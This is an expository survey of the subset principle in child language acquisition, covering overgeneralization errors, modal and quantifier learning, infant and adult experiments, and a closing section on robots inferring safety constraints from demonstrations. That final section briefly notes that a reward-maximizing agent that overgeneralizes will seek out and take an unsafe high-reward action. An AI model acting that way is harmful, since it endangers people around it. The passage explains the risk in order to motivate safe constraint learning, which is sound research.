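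In *A Maximum Entropy Model of Phonotactics and Phonotactic Learning*, Hayes and Wilson describe a learner that uses probabilities to work out which words are possible. It invents its own constraints and gives each one a weight. The higher the total weight of the constraints a word violates, the less probable the word is. For example, violating a constraint with weight 3 once makes a word about a twentieth as probable. The learner looks for constraints and weights that make the words it has heard as probable as possible. Because the probabilities of all words, heard or unheard, must add up to 1, it does this partly by making unheard kinds of words improbable. It can also learn that some words are merely odd, which a strict division into possible and impossible words can't express.

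A report from the European research project PACO-PLUS describes a simple statistical model of syntax learning that reproduces the general course of acquisition, including some overgeneralization, without any subset principle. The model learns from sentences paired with their meanings, so it has more information than Gold's learner.

These models replace the subset principle as a way of choosing among hypotheses, but they still need a set of hypotheses to choose from. In *How statistical learning can play well with Universal Grammar*, Pearl argues that statistics can help a child search the possible grammars but can't determine which grammars are possible. Hayes and Wilson's learner shows how much the set of hypotheses matters. It learned many restrictions on neighboring sounds with ordinary sound features, but Hayes and Wilson had to give it richer representations for stress and for vowels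 that must match at a distance.

### What a successful run can show

*Theory and predictions for the development of morphology and syntax* describes a computational model as a "proof of concept" for the theory it implements. Hoskey's best learner is likewise a proof of concept that a learner with limited processing can obey the subset principle and still learn all 3,072 languages. This learner needs information about which remaining languages are smallest, and the simulation doesn't show that children have that information.

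It also does not show that the learner would cope with a richer hypothesis class. CoLAG's grammars are combinations of parameter values, so the learner never has to choose between a general rule and a list of exceptions. In preliminary tests on smaller artificial sets of languages, Hoskey also found that learning took more work when many languages lay side by side than when they formed a few long chains.

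A failed run can be more informative than a successful one, because a single failure can refute a claim that a method always works. Hayes's extra constraint showed that his own algorithm does not always work, and the 100 simulated children who never learned that subjects were optional showed that Yang's remedy does not either.

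## Children's errors and the speech they hear

Children overgeneralize, and some do it for years. English speakers can say both *the chocolate melted* and *Mom melted the chocolate*, but *giggle* and *disappear* don't fit the second pattern. The psychologist Melissa Bowerman's two daughters used them that way in sentences like *Don't giggle me* and *he disappeared the green one*. In these *causative errors*, a child uses a verb like *giggle* to mean "make giggle".

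Bowerman kept tapes and diaries of the speech of two girls, C and E. In *The Acquisition of the English Causative Alternation*, Bowerman and Croft counted 225 causative errors from C and 92 from E. The errors began at about age two, were frequent between three and five, especially in C's speech, and essentially disappeared after about twelve. C misused *stay*, as in *stay the door open*, at least 43 times between the ages of two and ten.

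It is harder to say how often the girls got these verbs wrong. For verbs of motion in a particular direction, such as *fall* and *go*, the records contain 61 sentences in which C either made the error or used a correct phrase like *make it fall*. Forty-five of these (74 percent) are errors. C's real error rate must have been lower, because Bowerman was more likely to write down a mistake than a correct sentence, and because the total leaves out correct sentences with other verbs, such as *drop*.

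Past-tense errors are easier to measure because transcripts of ordinary conversation also show how often a child gets an irregular verb right. In 1992, Gary Marcus, Steven Pinker and colleagues examined more than 11,000 irregular past tenses from 83 children. The median rate of errors like *We holded the baby rabbits* was about 2.5 percent, and it stayed roughly constant from age two into the school years. These errors also eventually disappear.

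### Errors in speech and errors in grammar

The case for the subset principle assumes that a child who guesses too large a language cannot later narrow the guess, and the rare corrections that parents make may not be enough to change this. *A multiple process solution to the logical problem of language acquisition* (MacWhinney, 2004) reproduces an exchange in which a mother repeatedly told her child to say *Nobody likes me*. After eight rounds, the child said *Nobody don't likes me*. Yet Bowerman's daughters stopped saying things like *giggle me*. If their grammar had allowed such sentences, they must have had some way to narrow it, and a child who can do that may not need to avoid large guesses.

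One reply is that a child can say something her grammar doesn't allow. Pinker worked out a version of this in a 1989 theory of verb learning. His learner extends a pattern only to verbs of the same narrow class as those she has heard in it. From *roll the ball* she can go on to *bounce the ball*, but not to *disappear the ball*. She can still make mistakes, such as improvising *die it* when she can't think of the word *kill*. She may also have the wrong meaning for a verb. A child who thinks *fill* means something like "pour" will say *fill some salt into the bear*, as E did about a bear-shaped salt shaker. Hearing adults use *fill* when nobody is pouring anything will eventually correct her.

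Limited self-control could have the same effect. *Testing a computational model of causative overgeneralizations*, a study of five languages, considers the possibility that children's grammar is essentially adultlike in this area by four or five, and that afterwards they get better at holding back tempting errors.

Unlike a child who improvises, a child who misunderstands what she hears may have something to unlearn. If she takes *Play with blocks* for a statement without a subject, as the simulated children of Dey and Sakas do, the subset principle requires her to adopt a grammar that allows such statements. Misparsing and noise can therefore explain how a learner who follows the principle comes to overgeneralize, but she still needs a way to return to a narrower grammar.

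Bowerman and Croft doubt that improvisation explains their data. C went on misusing *stay* long after she knew *keep* and *leave*, and the girls often began to misuse a verb, such as *come* for *bring*, after using the right one for some time. Wrong meanings don't explain these errors either, because the girls used *come* and *go* as adults do in sentences without an object. Some errors, such as C's *Be it for a picture*, also fall outside even the broadest pattern that Pinker's theory allows. This suggests that the girls' grammar contained an overly general rule. But the evidence comes from two sisters, and children differ in how freely they make such errors.

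A child may also have a good reason to use the wrong form. In *The retreat from transitive-causative overgeneralization errors*, Ambridge and Ambridge present a diary of one child's speech up to the age of four. They argue that many of her errors, of the same kind as *I'm dancing it*, suited her meaning better than the adult form would have.

### Ways back from an error

In *preemption*, a child drops an error because she keeps hearing a different form in its place. A child who says *die it* hears adults say *kill it* where she would expect *die it*, and eventually she says *kill it* too. *Entrenchment* can happen without a competing form. A child who has heard *disappear* hundreds of times, always without an object, becomes less and less willing to give it one. Patricia Brooks and colleagues found that young children were less likely to say *I comed it* than *I arrived it*, presumably because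 they had learned *come* earlier and heard it more often.

Preemption and entrenchment are hard to separate, since every *he made it disappear* is both a rival to *he disappeared it* and another use of *disappear* without an object. Bowerman and Croft tried to isolate preemption by comparing verbs that have a one-word rival, such as *die* (*kill*), with verbs that have none, such as *disappear*. If preemption matters, errors with the first group should fade sooner. This was roughly true of one child, E, though she made fewer errors with those verbs to begin with. For the other child, C, errors with both groups declined in parallel.

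Bowerman and Croft suggest two reasons why preemption might be weak here. Hearing *kill* reminds the child that there is a verb with this meaning, so if she forgets the word, she may be more likely to use *die* instead. An error can also have more than one rival, since *fall it* can correspond to either *drop it* or *knock it down*. The errors also didn't become limited to verbs that resemble *melt* and *roll* in meaning. That left entrenchment, which Bowerman and Croft think may be the most powerful way for children to retreat from these errors. But they reached this conclusion by elimination, and some of C's most frequent errors were with *stay* and *go*, very common verbs that entrenchment should protect best. Common verbs also give a child more chances to make errors, so these counts aren't conclusive evidence against entrenchment. Irani (2018), in *How Children Learn to Disappear Causative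 Errors Using Positive Evidence*, objects that neither preemption nor entrenchment predicts which verbs children make causative errors with.

When researchers ask people to rate such errors, the results depend on the construction:

- *Preemption versus Entrenchment* reports ratings of sentences like *Daddy giggled the baby* by children and adults, 72 in each of three age groups. Preemption predicts that the error should sound worse the more often the verb occurs in phrases like *made the baby giggle*, and the ratings did not support this.
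- Ambridge, Pine and colleagues, in *Avoiding dative overgeneralisation errors*, did find an effect of preemption for errors like *I said her "no"*, in adults and in children as young as five.
- Ambridge (2012), in *How Do Children Restrict Their Linguistic Generalizations?*, found support for both mechanisms. Forms like *unclose* sounded worse the more frequent the plain verb (*close*) was, and also the more frequent the alternative (*open*) was.

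The linguist Charles Yang proposed a third means of retreat, which depends on how many words the child knows. In Yang's theory, a child treats a rule that could apply to *N* words as general only if it has at most *N* / ln *N* exceptions. Yang derives this limit from the time it would take to search through a list of exceptions before applying the rule. Suppose a child knows 20 verbs that might take an object as *melt* does, and has heard 14 of them used that way. The other 6 count as exceptions, and since the limit for 20 verbs is 6.7, she adopts the rule and says *disappear it*. Later she knows 60 such verbs and has heard 42 of them with an object. The share of exceptions is still 30 percent, but the 18 exceptions now exceed the limit of 14.7. She gives up the rule and uses an object only with the verbs she has heard take one.

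In Yang's theory, the child retreats because she has learned more words, without needing correction or a rival form. What she hasn't heard still matters, because verbs she knows but hasn't heard used in the pattern count as exceptions. If there is a threshold, the errors should end fairly suddenly, but those of Bowerman's daughters dwindled over years. The theory could fit this gradual decline if children apply the calculation separately to different groups of verbs.

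### MacWhinney's case against needing the rule

MacWhinney argues that several imperfect processes together make the subset principle unnecessary. Children begin cautiously, by learning patterns for single words. From *Bill gives the book to John*, a child learns where to put the giver, the gift and the recipient with *give*. From *Bill gives John the book*, she learns a second order for the same verb. Both patterns apply only to *give*, so she doesn't overgeneralize to *donate*, and she hasn't had to compare any languages.

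As the child learns more words, she begins to generalize across them and makes errors. *Goed*, supported by analogy with other verbs, then competes with *went*, supported by memory. That memory grows stronger each time she hears *went*, until *went* replaces *goed*. Children also monitor their own speech, as in *I gived, uh, gave my friend a peach*. Sometimes a child may need to work out what sets verbs like *shake* apart, so that she stops saying *I untied my shoes loose* but still says *I shook my shoes loose*. Finally, she can use indirect negative evidence, by predicting that *unsqueeze* should exist and noticing that nobody says it. MacWhinney regards this as a fallback because it requires more memory than simple competition. His other two proposals are to restrict the possible grammars and to accept a less strict standard of success than Gold's.

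In *Clarifying the logical problem of language acquisition*, Pinker (2004) replied that errors like *holded* and *Don't giggle me* show that children aren't simply conservative. They readily put new nouns into familiar sentences but are more careful about other changes, and a theory has to specify which generalizations they make. Pinker thinks MacWhinney leaves this out. For example, if hearing *deliver the package* eliminated *deliver him the package*, then hearing *fax the instructions* should eliminate *fax him the instructions*, which English speakers accept. Similarly, children never hear *goed*, but they also never hear *wugged*, which they readily produce when an experimenter teaches them a verb *wug*.

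Competition can explain the second pair, because *goed* has a rival in *went* and *wugged* has none. The first pair is harder to explain. One could appeal to entrenchment and say that people have heard *deliver* far more often than *fax*, but then the theory must specify how much experience is enough. Pinker also points out that Gold's theorem rules out learning the whole class of finite-state grammars, where MacWhinney had looked for a solution, so a smaller class would be needed.

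In *The Multiple Processes Approach*, his reply to twelve commentaries, MacWhinney said critics were wrong to take his learner as strictly conservative, because its cautious word-by-word patterns compete with broader generalizations. He agreed that learning has to begin with some built-in structure, which in his view is the ability to form word-by-word patterns. He also accepted that it isn't enough to say that all the factors interact, and that researchers still have to work out how.

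MacWhinney's case is strongest for errors like *goed*, where the child can hear adults say *went* instead. It is weaker for mistakes about meaning. If a child thinks *him* can mean Tom in *John wants Tom to admire him*, adults will use the same sentence she does, so she will hear no competing form.

### When "have to" could mean "can"

The words *can* and *have to* pose a problem of this kind. *Finding Modal Force* (Dieuleveut 2021) gives the example of a traveler on an island who comes to a fork and is told, "You sig take the road through the forest." The other road is no use if *sig* means "have to", but it may be fine if *sig* means "can". Linguists call such words *modals*, and distinguish those that express possibility, like *can* and *may*, from those that express necessity, like *must* and *have to*.

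Anything that must happen can happen, so if you have to take the forest road, you can take it. A child who thinks that *have to* means "can" will therefore never hear a true use of it that contradicts this. But a child who thinks that *can* means "have to" will soon hear *can* used when there are several options. Under the subset principle, applied to meanings, children should begin with necessity.

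In *Finding the force*, Dieuleveut, van Dooren and colleagues (2022) asked whether children need such a bias or could learn the difference from what they hear. They used recordings of 12 English children playing at home with their mothers, made roughly between the children's second and third birthdays. The mothers used about three possibility modals for every necessity modal. *Can* made up 57 percent of adults' modal sentences, and *have to* 12 percent.

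Negation could in theory solve the problem. If a child hears *you don't have to go this way* when there is clearly a choice, *have to* can't mean "can", because the sentence would then mean that going this way is impossible. But the mothers negated only 4.5 percent of their uses of *have to*. Other necessity modals behave differently. For example, *you must not go* doesn't mean that going is unnecessary. Even *don't have to* can mislead, as when a parent says *you don't have to shout* and means "stop shouting".

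To test how much can be inferred from the rest of the conversation, Dieuleveut and colleagues gave adults written excerpts from the recordings with a modal blanked out. The adults saw the sentence and the seven lines before it, and chose between a possibility modal and a necessity modal. In other versions they saw the sentence alone, or with nonsense in place of its content words. For the mothers' sentences, adults who saw the full excerpts usually chose correctly. One useful clue was whether the action was desirable, because people typically use necessity modals for things the listener would rather not do, such as homework. The adults had most trouble with necessity modals in negative sentences, which were supposed to solve the problem.

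Dieuleveut and colleagues then used the same task to test the children. If a child uses *have to* as adults do, adults should be able to guess it from the context. In *Assessing how the linguistic input affects children’s mastery of modals* (2023), Dieuleveut, Cournane and Hacquard repeated this test on a larger scale, with 332 adults and 200 excerpts from ten of the children. Random guesses would be correct 50 percent of the time.

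| Who said the sentence | Correct guesses for *can* | Correct guesses for *have to* |
|---|---|---|
| mothers | 81.5% | 82.0% |
| children, 2022 study | 79.6% | 60.2% |
| children, 2023 study | 75.2% | 54.9% |

The children used *can* much as adults do, but often said *have to* where adults would expect *can*. Children with a bias toward necessity should do the reverse, using *have to* correctly early on and tending to use *can* for things that are necessary. Dieuleveut and colleagues conclude that children show no sign of this bias and, given how informative conversations are, don't need it. The second conclusion goes further than the evidence. The guessing task shows that adults who already know what possibility and necessity are can find the information in conversations, and the children's trouble with *have to* suggests that two-year-olds don't yet make full use of it.

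There is similar evidence about *every*, which a child might take to mean "some". Ezer Rasin and Athulya Aravind found that, of the sentences with *every* that children heard, only 1.75 percent directly ruled out this meaning. But in 17 percent of its uses in questions and statements, "some" would have made the sentence pointless, as when someone asks whether anyone is here after people have obviously arrived. A child who assumes that adults don't say pointless things could learn from these sentences that *every* doesn't mean "some".

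### Why some children do better with "have to"

The 2023 study also looked for differences in the mothers' speech that might explain why some children used *have to* better than others. How much the mothers talked, how long their sentences were and how often they said *have to* made no detectable difference. The children who did better had mothers who used more modals overall and negated *have to* more often. Adults correctly guessed 73.8 percent of one boy's uses of *have to*, the highest score in the group, and 39.6 percent of one girl's, the lowest. The boy's mother also negated *have to* most often, in 9 percent of her uses, and the girl's mother did so least often, in 1.5 percent.

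This is a problem for the earlier argument that negation is too rare and too misleading to help. Perhaps a few clear cases are enough. But those percentages amount to about 25 recorded sentences from one mother and 2 from the other. With ten children and several possible factors, a correlation can also easily arise by chance.

French provides another test of whether children hear too few necessity modals, because 62 percent of the modals in French speech to children express necessity. *Children's Understanding of Modal Force*, a 2025 study of 36 French children aged three to five, found that they still accepted sentences like "Cora has to take the brown road" too often when both roads were open, which is the error the subset principle is supposed to prevent.

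Adults can also wrongly accept a necessity word when more than one option is open. In a 2021 experiment, Dieuleveut, Cournane and Hacquard taught adults invented modals from a fictional dialect of English. Some participants learned a word only from situations with a single option left, and were then asked whether it was also correct when two options were open. When the sentences were about where some keys must be, they accepted the word only 24 percent of the time, so most had learned that it meant necessity. When the sentences were about which road to take, they accepted it 77 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the English word *must*. The researchers suggest that in the road scenes people took the word to mean "be able to". These adults understood necessity, so children's errors with *have to* needn't come from immature reasoning.

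### Errors that leave no trace

None of this shows that children never start with the stronger meaning. Suppose a one-year-old first took *can* to mean "have to". Since *can* is the most common modal in her mother's speech, she would soon hear it in situations with several options, and she could correct the mistake before she said the word. The recordings would then show a two-year-old using *can* correctly, as they do. The guessing task also tests only whether a child uses a word in the same situations as adults, which a child might do without fully knowing what the word means.

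The same goes for grammar. If a child predicts *unsqueeze* but rejects it without ever saying it, her grammar was too large for a while, but the error won't appear in a diary of her speech.

Recordings also miss most of what a child says. If they capture 1 percent of her speech, there is a 90 percent chance that they will contain none of the ten times she made a particular error. Diaries catch more of the striking errors but seldom show how often the child got the same thing right. A child who misunderstands *him* or *have to* may just nod, so only a test of what she thinks the sentence means can reveal the mistake.

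## Experiments with children, infants and adults

### Sentences with two readings

An experimenter can test how a child understands a sentence by telling a story and asking whether the sentence is true of it. The test is most informative when the sentence has two readings and only one fits the story. For example, *Every horse didn't jump over the fence* can mean that no horse jumped, or only that not all of them did. Both readings are true if no horse jumped, but only the second is true if some jumped and others didn't. The first is called the *strong* reading because it is true in fewer situations, and the second is called the *weak* reading.

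In 1994 Stephen Crain, Weijia Ni and Laura Conway proposed the *semantic subset principle*, under which children start with the strong reading. The reasoning is the same as for *can* and *have to*. If adults use the horse sentence only to mean that none jumped, hearing them say it truthfully won't correct a child who thinks it means "not all jumped". But a child who starts with the strong reading can add the weak one if she hears the sentence when a few horses did jump.

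Four- and five-year-olds do prefer the strong reading of the horse sentence, but perhaps for another reason. Lidz (2004) describes an "isomorphism effect", in which children interpret *every* and *not* according to their positions in the sentence. *Every* comes first, so the child understands "for every horse, it didn't jump", which is the strong reading. Lidz and Musolino (2002) compared four-year-olds learning English with four-year-olds learning Kannada, a language of southern India, and concluded that children's interpretation depends on the words' position in the structure of the sentence, not their order.

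The semantic subset principle doesn't predict a reading for some of the sentences that show this effect. *Cookie Monster didn't eat two slices of pizza* can mean that he ate fewer than two, or that there are two slices he didn't eat. If there were four slices, the first reading is stronger, because someone who eats fewer than two leaves at least three. If there were only two, the second is stronger, because it means he ate nothing. Neither reading is stronger in every situation, yet children strongly prefer the first, which follows the sentence's structure.

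A better test needs a sentence whose structure favors the weak reading. In *When Children are Stronger than Adults*, Moscati suggested looking at verbs like *must* and *may*, which create similar ambiguities when combined with negation. Moscati and Crain later tested Italian five-year-olds with sentences like *può non esserci una mucca nella scatola* ("there may not be a cow in the box"), where *può* ("may") comes before *non* ("not"). The closed box could contain a horse alone or a horse and a cow. Adults strongly favored the weak reading, which is true here because the cow may be missing. Even though the word order favors that reading, the children strongly favored "there cannot be a cow", which is false here.

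Other studies point the same way, with some complications:

- Koring, Meroni and Moscati (2018), in *Strong and Weak Readings in the Domain of Worlds*, tested Dutch five- and six-year-olds on *hoeft niet*, which for adults can only mean "need not". The children's answers suggested that they took it to mean "must not", although the principle did not explain the whole pattern of results.
- Notley, Zhou and Crain (2016), in *Children's interpretation of conjunction in the scope of negation*, tested English- and Mandarin-speaking children between three and five on *The elephant didn't eat both the carrot and the capsicum*. English-speaking adults usually take this to mean that the elephant left at least one of them. The strong reading is that it ate neither, and Notley and colleagues present the children's answers as new evidence for the principle.

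Children can give wrong answers about closed boxes for other reasons. A child who has already decided that the box contains a cow will reject "there may not be a cow" on either reading. The preference also lasts oddly long, since a five-year-old has been hearing examples for years. Perhaps children hear sentences like these too rarely to correct it quickly.

### The case against the semantic subset principle

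Gualmini and Schwarz (2009), in *Solving Learnability Problems in the Acquisition of Semantics*, argued that a child can recover from a weak reading without being told that it is wrong. As Dieuleveut, Van Dooren and colleagues (2019) explain, the solution uses negation and similar contexts, where the weak reading becomes the stronger one. The word *if* has the same effect. Suppose again that adults use the horse sentence only to mean that none jumped, and a child thinks it means that not all did. A parent says, "If every horse didn't jump, the farmer will cry." Half the horses jump, and the farmer doesn't cry. The parent's prediction is false on the child's reading but not on the adult one. If the child trusts the parent, she has a reason to drop the weak reading, even though she has heard only a true sentence.

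Moscati and Crain pointed out that only 6 to 11 percent of the sentences children hear are embedded in other sentences, and that very few of those are likely to contain the right combination of words. Negated uses of *have to* were similarly rare in the recordings Dieuleveut studied. The solution is also limited to meanings. If a child's grammar wrongly allows *donate the museum a painting*, adding *if* or *not* to other sentences won't reveal the mistake.

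A second objection is that children may have both readings from the start. In 2008 Gualmini and colleagues found that, with a carefully chosen context, young children accept some readings that they had seemed to lack. Romoli, Moscati and colleagues extended this work to sentences with modals. A child who allows both readings accepts the sentence in every situation where the weak one is true, so she already has the larger hypothesis, even if she usually prefers the strong reading. A preference for the strong reading in one story therefore doesn't show that her grammar excludes the weak one.

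In *Why We Should Abandon the Semantic Subset Principle*, Musolino, Laity d'Agostino and Piantadosi (2019) argued that Moscati and Crain had never clearly defined the hypothesis, had left out important facts, had contradicted the theory they were defending and had failed to answer the main alternatives. Musolino and colleagues concluded that the principle is obsolete and that more powerful accounts of learning should replace it. These objections weaken the case for an innate rule, but a replacement still has to explain why Italian five-year-olds reject a sentence that adults accept.

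### Infants who hear two patterns at once

Infants can't judge sentences, but they may listen longer to one kind of sound than to another. Gerken (2005), in *Decisions, decisions*, used this to study nine-month-olds who heard four invented words for two minutes. Some heard *leledi*, *wiwije*, *jijili* and *dedewe*, in which the first two syllables are the same and the third is different (AAB). Others heard *leledi*, *wiwidi*, *jijidi* and *dededi*, which also fit a narrower pattern because they all end in *di*. Still others heard ABA versions, such as *ledile*.

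Gerken then played new words with both patterns and measured how long the infants listened. Each row of the table represents 16 infants.

| Words heard first | Test words | Listening time, same pattern | Listening time, other pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| different final syllables | all new syllables, like *kokoba* | 13.5 seconds | 10.1 seconds |
| all ending in *di* | all new syllables, like *kokoba* | 10.7 seconds | 10.2 seconds |
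| all ending in *di* | new syllables with *di*, like *kokodi* | 9.3 seconds | 6.3 seconds |

(For infants in the ABA groups, *di* was in the middle.) The differences in the first and third rows are statistically significant, but the one in the second row is not. The infants seem to have learned the broad pattern only when the narrow one wasn't available.

Gerken noted that the subset principle could explain this result, but so could statistical learning, in which infants find it unlikely that every word would end in *di* by chance. A simpler explanation is that infants may have learned only that words end in *di*, which was enough to distinguish words like *kokodi* from words like *kodiko* in the third test. That pattern is not a subset of AAB, since it also allows *kopodi*. An infant who learned only this pattern was not following the subset principle, which would also have required words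 to begin with a repeated syllable. The comparison between the first two rows is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the difference between the two groups' preferences was not itself significant (p = 0.11).

A second study, *Infants use rational decision criteria for choosing among models of their input* (Gerken, 2010), tested how easily infants would give up the narrow pattern. Eighteen infants heard two minutes of words with *di*, but three of the last five words had other syllables in its place. These infants did listen longer to new words with the broad pattern, and this time the difference from the earlier *di* group was significant. Another 18 infants heard two minutes of Andean music followed by the same five words and showed no preference, so those five words weren't enough by themselves to produce the effect.

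Gerken compares this to guessing a rule for the numbers 80, 10, 200 and 30. "Divisible by 10" seems likely, but if the next numbers are 58 and 142, one should switch to "divisible by 2" at once, even though most of the numbers fit the old rule. Both a learner who follows the subset principle and a statistical learner would switch in the same way.

A much larger study casts doubt on the results in which infants generalized broadly. Gerken's design builds on a 1999 experiment by Gary Marcus and colleagues, which found that seven-month-olds could learn patterns like ABA and ABB. Rabagliati, Ferguson and Lew‐Williams (2018), in *The profile of abstract rule learning in infancy*, combined 63 experiments of this kind and described the findings as messy and sometimes contradictory. Visser, Geambasu and colleagues (2026), in *ManyBabies 3*, then report that when 30 laboratories jointly repeated the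 basic experiment, 650 infants aged five to twelve months showed no sign of having learned the pattern. The data were about 30 times as probable if the infants had no preference as if they had one.

The laboratories used different syllables from Gerken's and twelve test trials instead of four. Gerken had chosen four because pilot tests with more trials showed no effect, so infants may learn the pattern and quickly lose interest. But if infants can't reliably learn the broad pattern, their failure to show it after hearing *leledi* and *wiwidi* is not evidence for or against a preference for narrow hypotheses.

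### Sound patterns in older infants and adults

Accidental narrow patterns can also keep infants from learning a broad one. Eleven-month-olds can learn from four words that the two consonants in a word must share a property, such as being made in the same part of the mouth. In *Infant Learning is Influenced by Local Spurious Generalizations* (2016), infants heard 24 different words in random order, and a few pairs happened to share something more specific, such as the consonants *p* and *t*. The infants showed no sign of learning the general rule. A learner who applied the subset principle to all the words would have ignored these coincidences, because other words in the list contradict them, but the infants seem to have given too much weight to a few words.

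Adults sometimes generalize broadly at first and narrow later, the opposite of the order the subset principle predicts. In *Rapid generalization in phonotactic learning*, Tal Linzen and Gillian Gallagher (2017) taught adults an invented language whose words began with only some of the consonants of a particular type. After a short exposure, the adults accepted new words beginning with other consonants of that type as readily as words beginning with the ones they had heard. They started to prefer the familiar consonants only after more exposure, and still accepted the others to some extent.

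How cautious adults are also depends on the rest of the language. Elizabeth Wonnacott and colleagues taught adults invented languages in which verbs could occur in two constructions. Adults who had heard a new verb in only one construction were willing to use it in the other if most verbs in the language occurred in both, but were more likely to keep it where they had heard it if each verb occurred in only one. The evidence about the new verb was the same in both cases, so the adults had learned from the other verbs how far to generalize, rather than just choosing the narrowest hypothesis for each verb.

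### Dogs, poodles and apples

A child who hears a new word for a poodle could take it to mean "poodle", "dog" or "animal". By the subset principle she should choose "poodle", or something narrower, such as the name of that particular dog. But children often choose the middle level, "dog", which psychologists call the *basic level*. If the word is *poodle*, hearing it used for other poodles won't contradict this guess, because every poodle is also a dog.

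Choe and Papafragou (2023) studied how adults get to the narrower meaning in *The acquisition of subordinate nouns as pragmatic inference*. A cartoon character called Sally showed 53 people an object, such as a red apple, and named it with an invented word, such as *mipen*. The participants then had to pick out all the *mipens* from 18 pictures. In half the trials, Sally also showed them a second object of the same kind, such as a green apple, and called it a *kalmick*.

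When people had heard only *mipen*, 44 percent of their answers were narrow (only red apples) and 22 percent were at the middle level (all apples). When they had also heard *kalmick*, 79 percent were narrow and 0.5 percent were at the middle level. Most of the remaining answers fell between these two levels. Even without the second word, people showed only a weak preference for the middle level. In some earlier experiments, up to 76 percent of answers were at the middle level, but Choe and Papafragou counted an answer as middle-level only if people clicked on all seven apples.

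The green apple works partly as a negative example. If nothing can be both a *kalmick* and a *mipen*, then *mipen* can't mean "apple". But this excludes only green apples, and most people excluded yellow ones too. Choe and Papafragou argue that the second word shows how specific Sally means to be. In another experiment with 90 adults, 81 percent of answers were narrow when Sally named the green apple, compared with 57 percent when she pointed at it without naming it.

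Children can make similar inferences. In experiments by Felix Wang and John Trueswell, adults and children between three and five usually took a word to mean "dog" even when they had heard it only for dalmatians. They chose "dalmatian" when they were also learning a second word for other dogs, but not when the second word was for birds. In *Acquiring words beyond the basic level*, Choe (2025) found that children consider what the speaker knows when drawing such conclusions.

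Learners who prefer the middle level also need help with broader words like *animal*. Choe and Papafragou (2025) found in *Distributional signatures of superordinate nouns* that, in speech to children, these words occur more often than words like *dog* in plurals, in questions with *what* or *which*, and after phrases like *kind of*. When adults heard invented words in these contexts, they were more likely to guess a broad meaning. The grammar around a word can therefore lead a learner to a broader hypothesis before she has seen an example that requires it.

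In Xu and Tenenbaum's (2007) Bayesian account, if a learner sees three dalmatians in a row labelled with a new word, that would be a suspicious coincidence if the word meant "dog", so the learner shifts toward "dalmatian". The shift grows stronger with more such examples.

Timing also affects how narrowly people interpret a new word. Caplan (2025), in *Word learning as category formation*, reanalyzed earlier experiments in which people saw several examples either side by side or one after another. People inferred narrower meanings when they saw more examples and, independently, when they saw them side by side. The standard Bayesian account predicts the first effect but not the second, because the examples are the same either way. In Caplan's own model, learners build a meaning from the features they notice, check it against the next example and revise it only if it fits badly, without ever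 comparing a full list of possible meanings.

### Reflexives in a second language

Adults learning a second language can show whether the subset principle still applies when the learner already knows a language with a wider value of a parameter. English *himself* has the narrowest value of the governing category parameter, while Korean *caki* can refer to someone outside its clause. A Korean speaker who followed the principle would start English with the narrowest value, and one who carried over the Korean value would accept too many meanings for *himself*.

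In 1986 Daniel Finer and Ellen Broselow asked six Korean speakers learning English to match sentences to pictures. When *himself* was in a tensed clause, the learners nearly always chose the nearer antecedent, as English speakers do. When it was in an infinitive, as in *John wants Tom to admire himself*, they often chose the more distant one. The result is puzzling for both predictions, since the learners had neither the English setting nor the Korean one. It resembles one of the parameter's middle values, which requires the antecedent to be within the smallest tensed clause containing the reflexive. In 1990 Makiko Hirakawa reported that Japanese speakers learning English also often chose distant antecedents.

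These second-language learners did not reliably start with the smallest language. They may have started with their first language and changed it in response to what they heard, so their results are weak evidence about a child who has no earlier language. They can also learn from teachers who correct them. Matching a sentence to one picture shows only which meaning a learner prefers. Someone who chooses Tom may think that *himself* could also mean John, so even correct answers don't prove that a learner has the English setting.

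### Rule, statistics or memory

A narrow choice can come from the subset principle, from a judgment about coincidences or from memory for details that the examples share. The three explanations make different predictions if the experimenter changes how many examples people see and when they see them:

| Source of the narrow choice | One example | More examples of the same narrow kind | The same examples, one after another |
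|---|---|---|---|
| subset principle | narrowest meaning available | no change | no change |
| statistics | depends on prior preferences | narrower | no change |
| memory for details | depends on what people notice | narrower if the details repeat | broader if the details fade |

The word-learning results fit the subset principle poorly. People often take a new word to mean "dog" after one example, and their interpretations become narrower with more examples even though the first already allowed the narrow meaning. The effect of timing suggests that memory plays a role, although a statistical learner with imperfect memory might show it too. Gerken's infant experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, because Gerken didn't vary the number or timing of the words that fit the narrow pattern.

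But a learner who follows the subset principle can still choose "dog" if she does not yet consider "poodle" as a possible meaning. Similarly, the infants' generalization to *kokodi* is consistent with the principle only if their hypotheses did not include a language of just the four words they had heard. To test the principle, an experimenter needs separate evidence about which hypotheses the learner has.

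Such evidence is hard to get without changing the learner. In a 1997 study by Sandra Waxman and colleagues, preschoolers learned a word for one kind of dog when the experimenter explained that these dogs pull sleds and don't help find birds. When they heard only that the dogs had just taken a bubble bath, they didn't choose the narrow meaning. The children were clearly able to learn it, but they may have considered it only because of the explanation.

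## Agents told only that the demonstrations were safe

Engineers who train robots often find it easier to record safe behavior than to write down the limits that make it safe. A robot that learns from these records must infer the set of permitted behaviors from safe demonstrations, much as a child infers a language from its sentences. Negative examples are scarce for a more practical reason than in language, since collecting one may mean crashing a car.

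The robot's mistakes also matter more than a child's. A child whose grammar allows *donate the museum a painting* may never have a reason to say it. But an agent that maximizes a reward searches all the actions it classifies as permitted for the one with the highest reward, so if it has overgeneralized to include an unsafe action with a high reward, it will probably find that action and take it.

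### Limits on averages

Lindner, Chen and colleagues apply a nearly pure form of the subset principle in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2024). Their method, CoCoRL, learns which *policies* are permitted. A policy determines what an agent does in each situation, possibly with some randomness. Each step has one or more *costs*, which measure undesirable things such as driving too close to another car. Each cost has a *threshold*, the highest average total per run that a policy may accumulate. The agent is told neither the costs nor the thresholds, only that several demonstrators, who may have had quite different aims, all kept within the thresholds.

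The agent can measure *features* of each step, such as whether the car is speeding. If it adds up a feature over a run and averages the totals over many runs, it gets the policy's *feature expectation*. (Later steps count for less, but this doesn't affect the argument.) CoCoRL assumes that every cost is a weighted sum of the features. If **f**(π) lists the feature expectations of policy π, φ contains the weights and ξ is the threshold, each constraint has the form

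φ · **f**(π) ≤ ξ.

Suppose that policies π₁ and π₂ both satisfy this. Before each run, the agent could pick π₁ with probability λ and π₂ otherwise. The average cost of doing so is

λ φ · **f**(π₁) + (1 − λ) φ · **f**(π₂) ≤ λξ + (1 − λ)ξ = ξ,

so the mixture is permitted too. The permitted set is therefore convex, and it contains the whole convex hull of the demonstrations. Any policy whose feature expectations fall inside the hull is safe, even if it looks nothing like a demonstration, because the constraints depend only on those numbers. The demonstrators need not have been good at their tasks.

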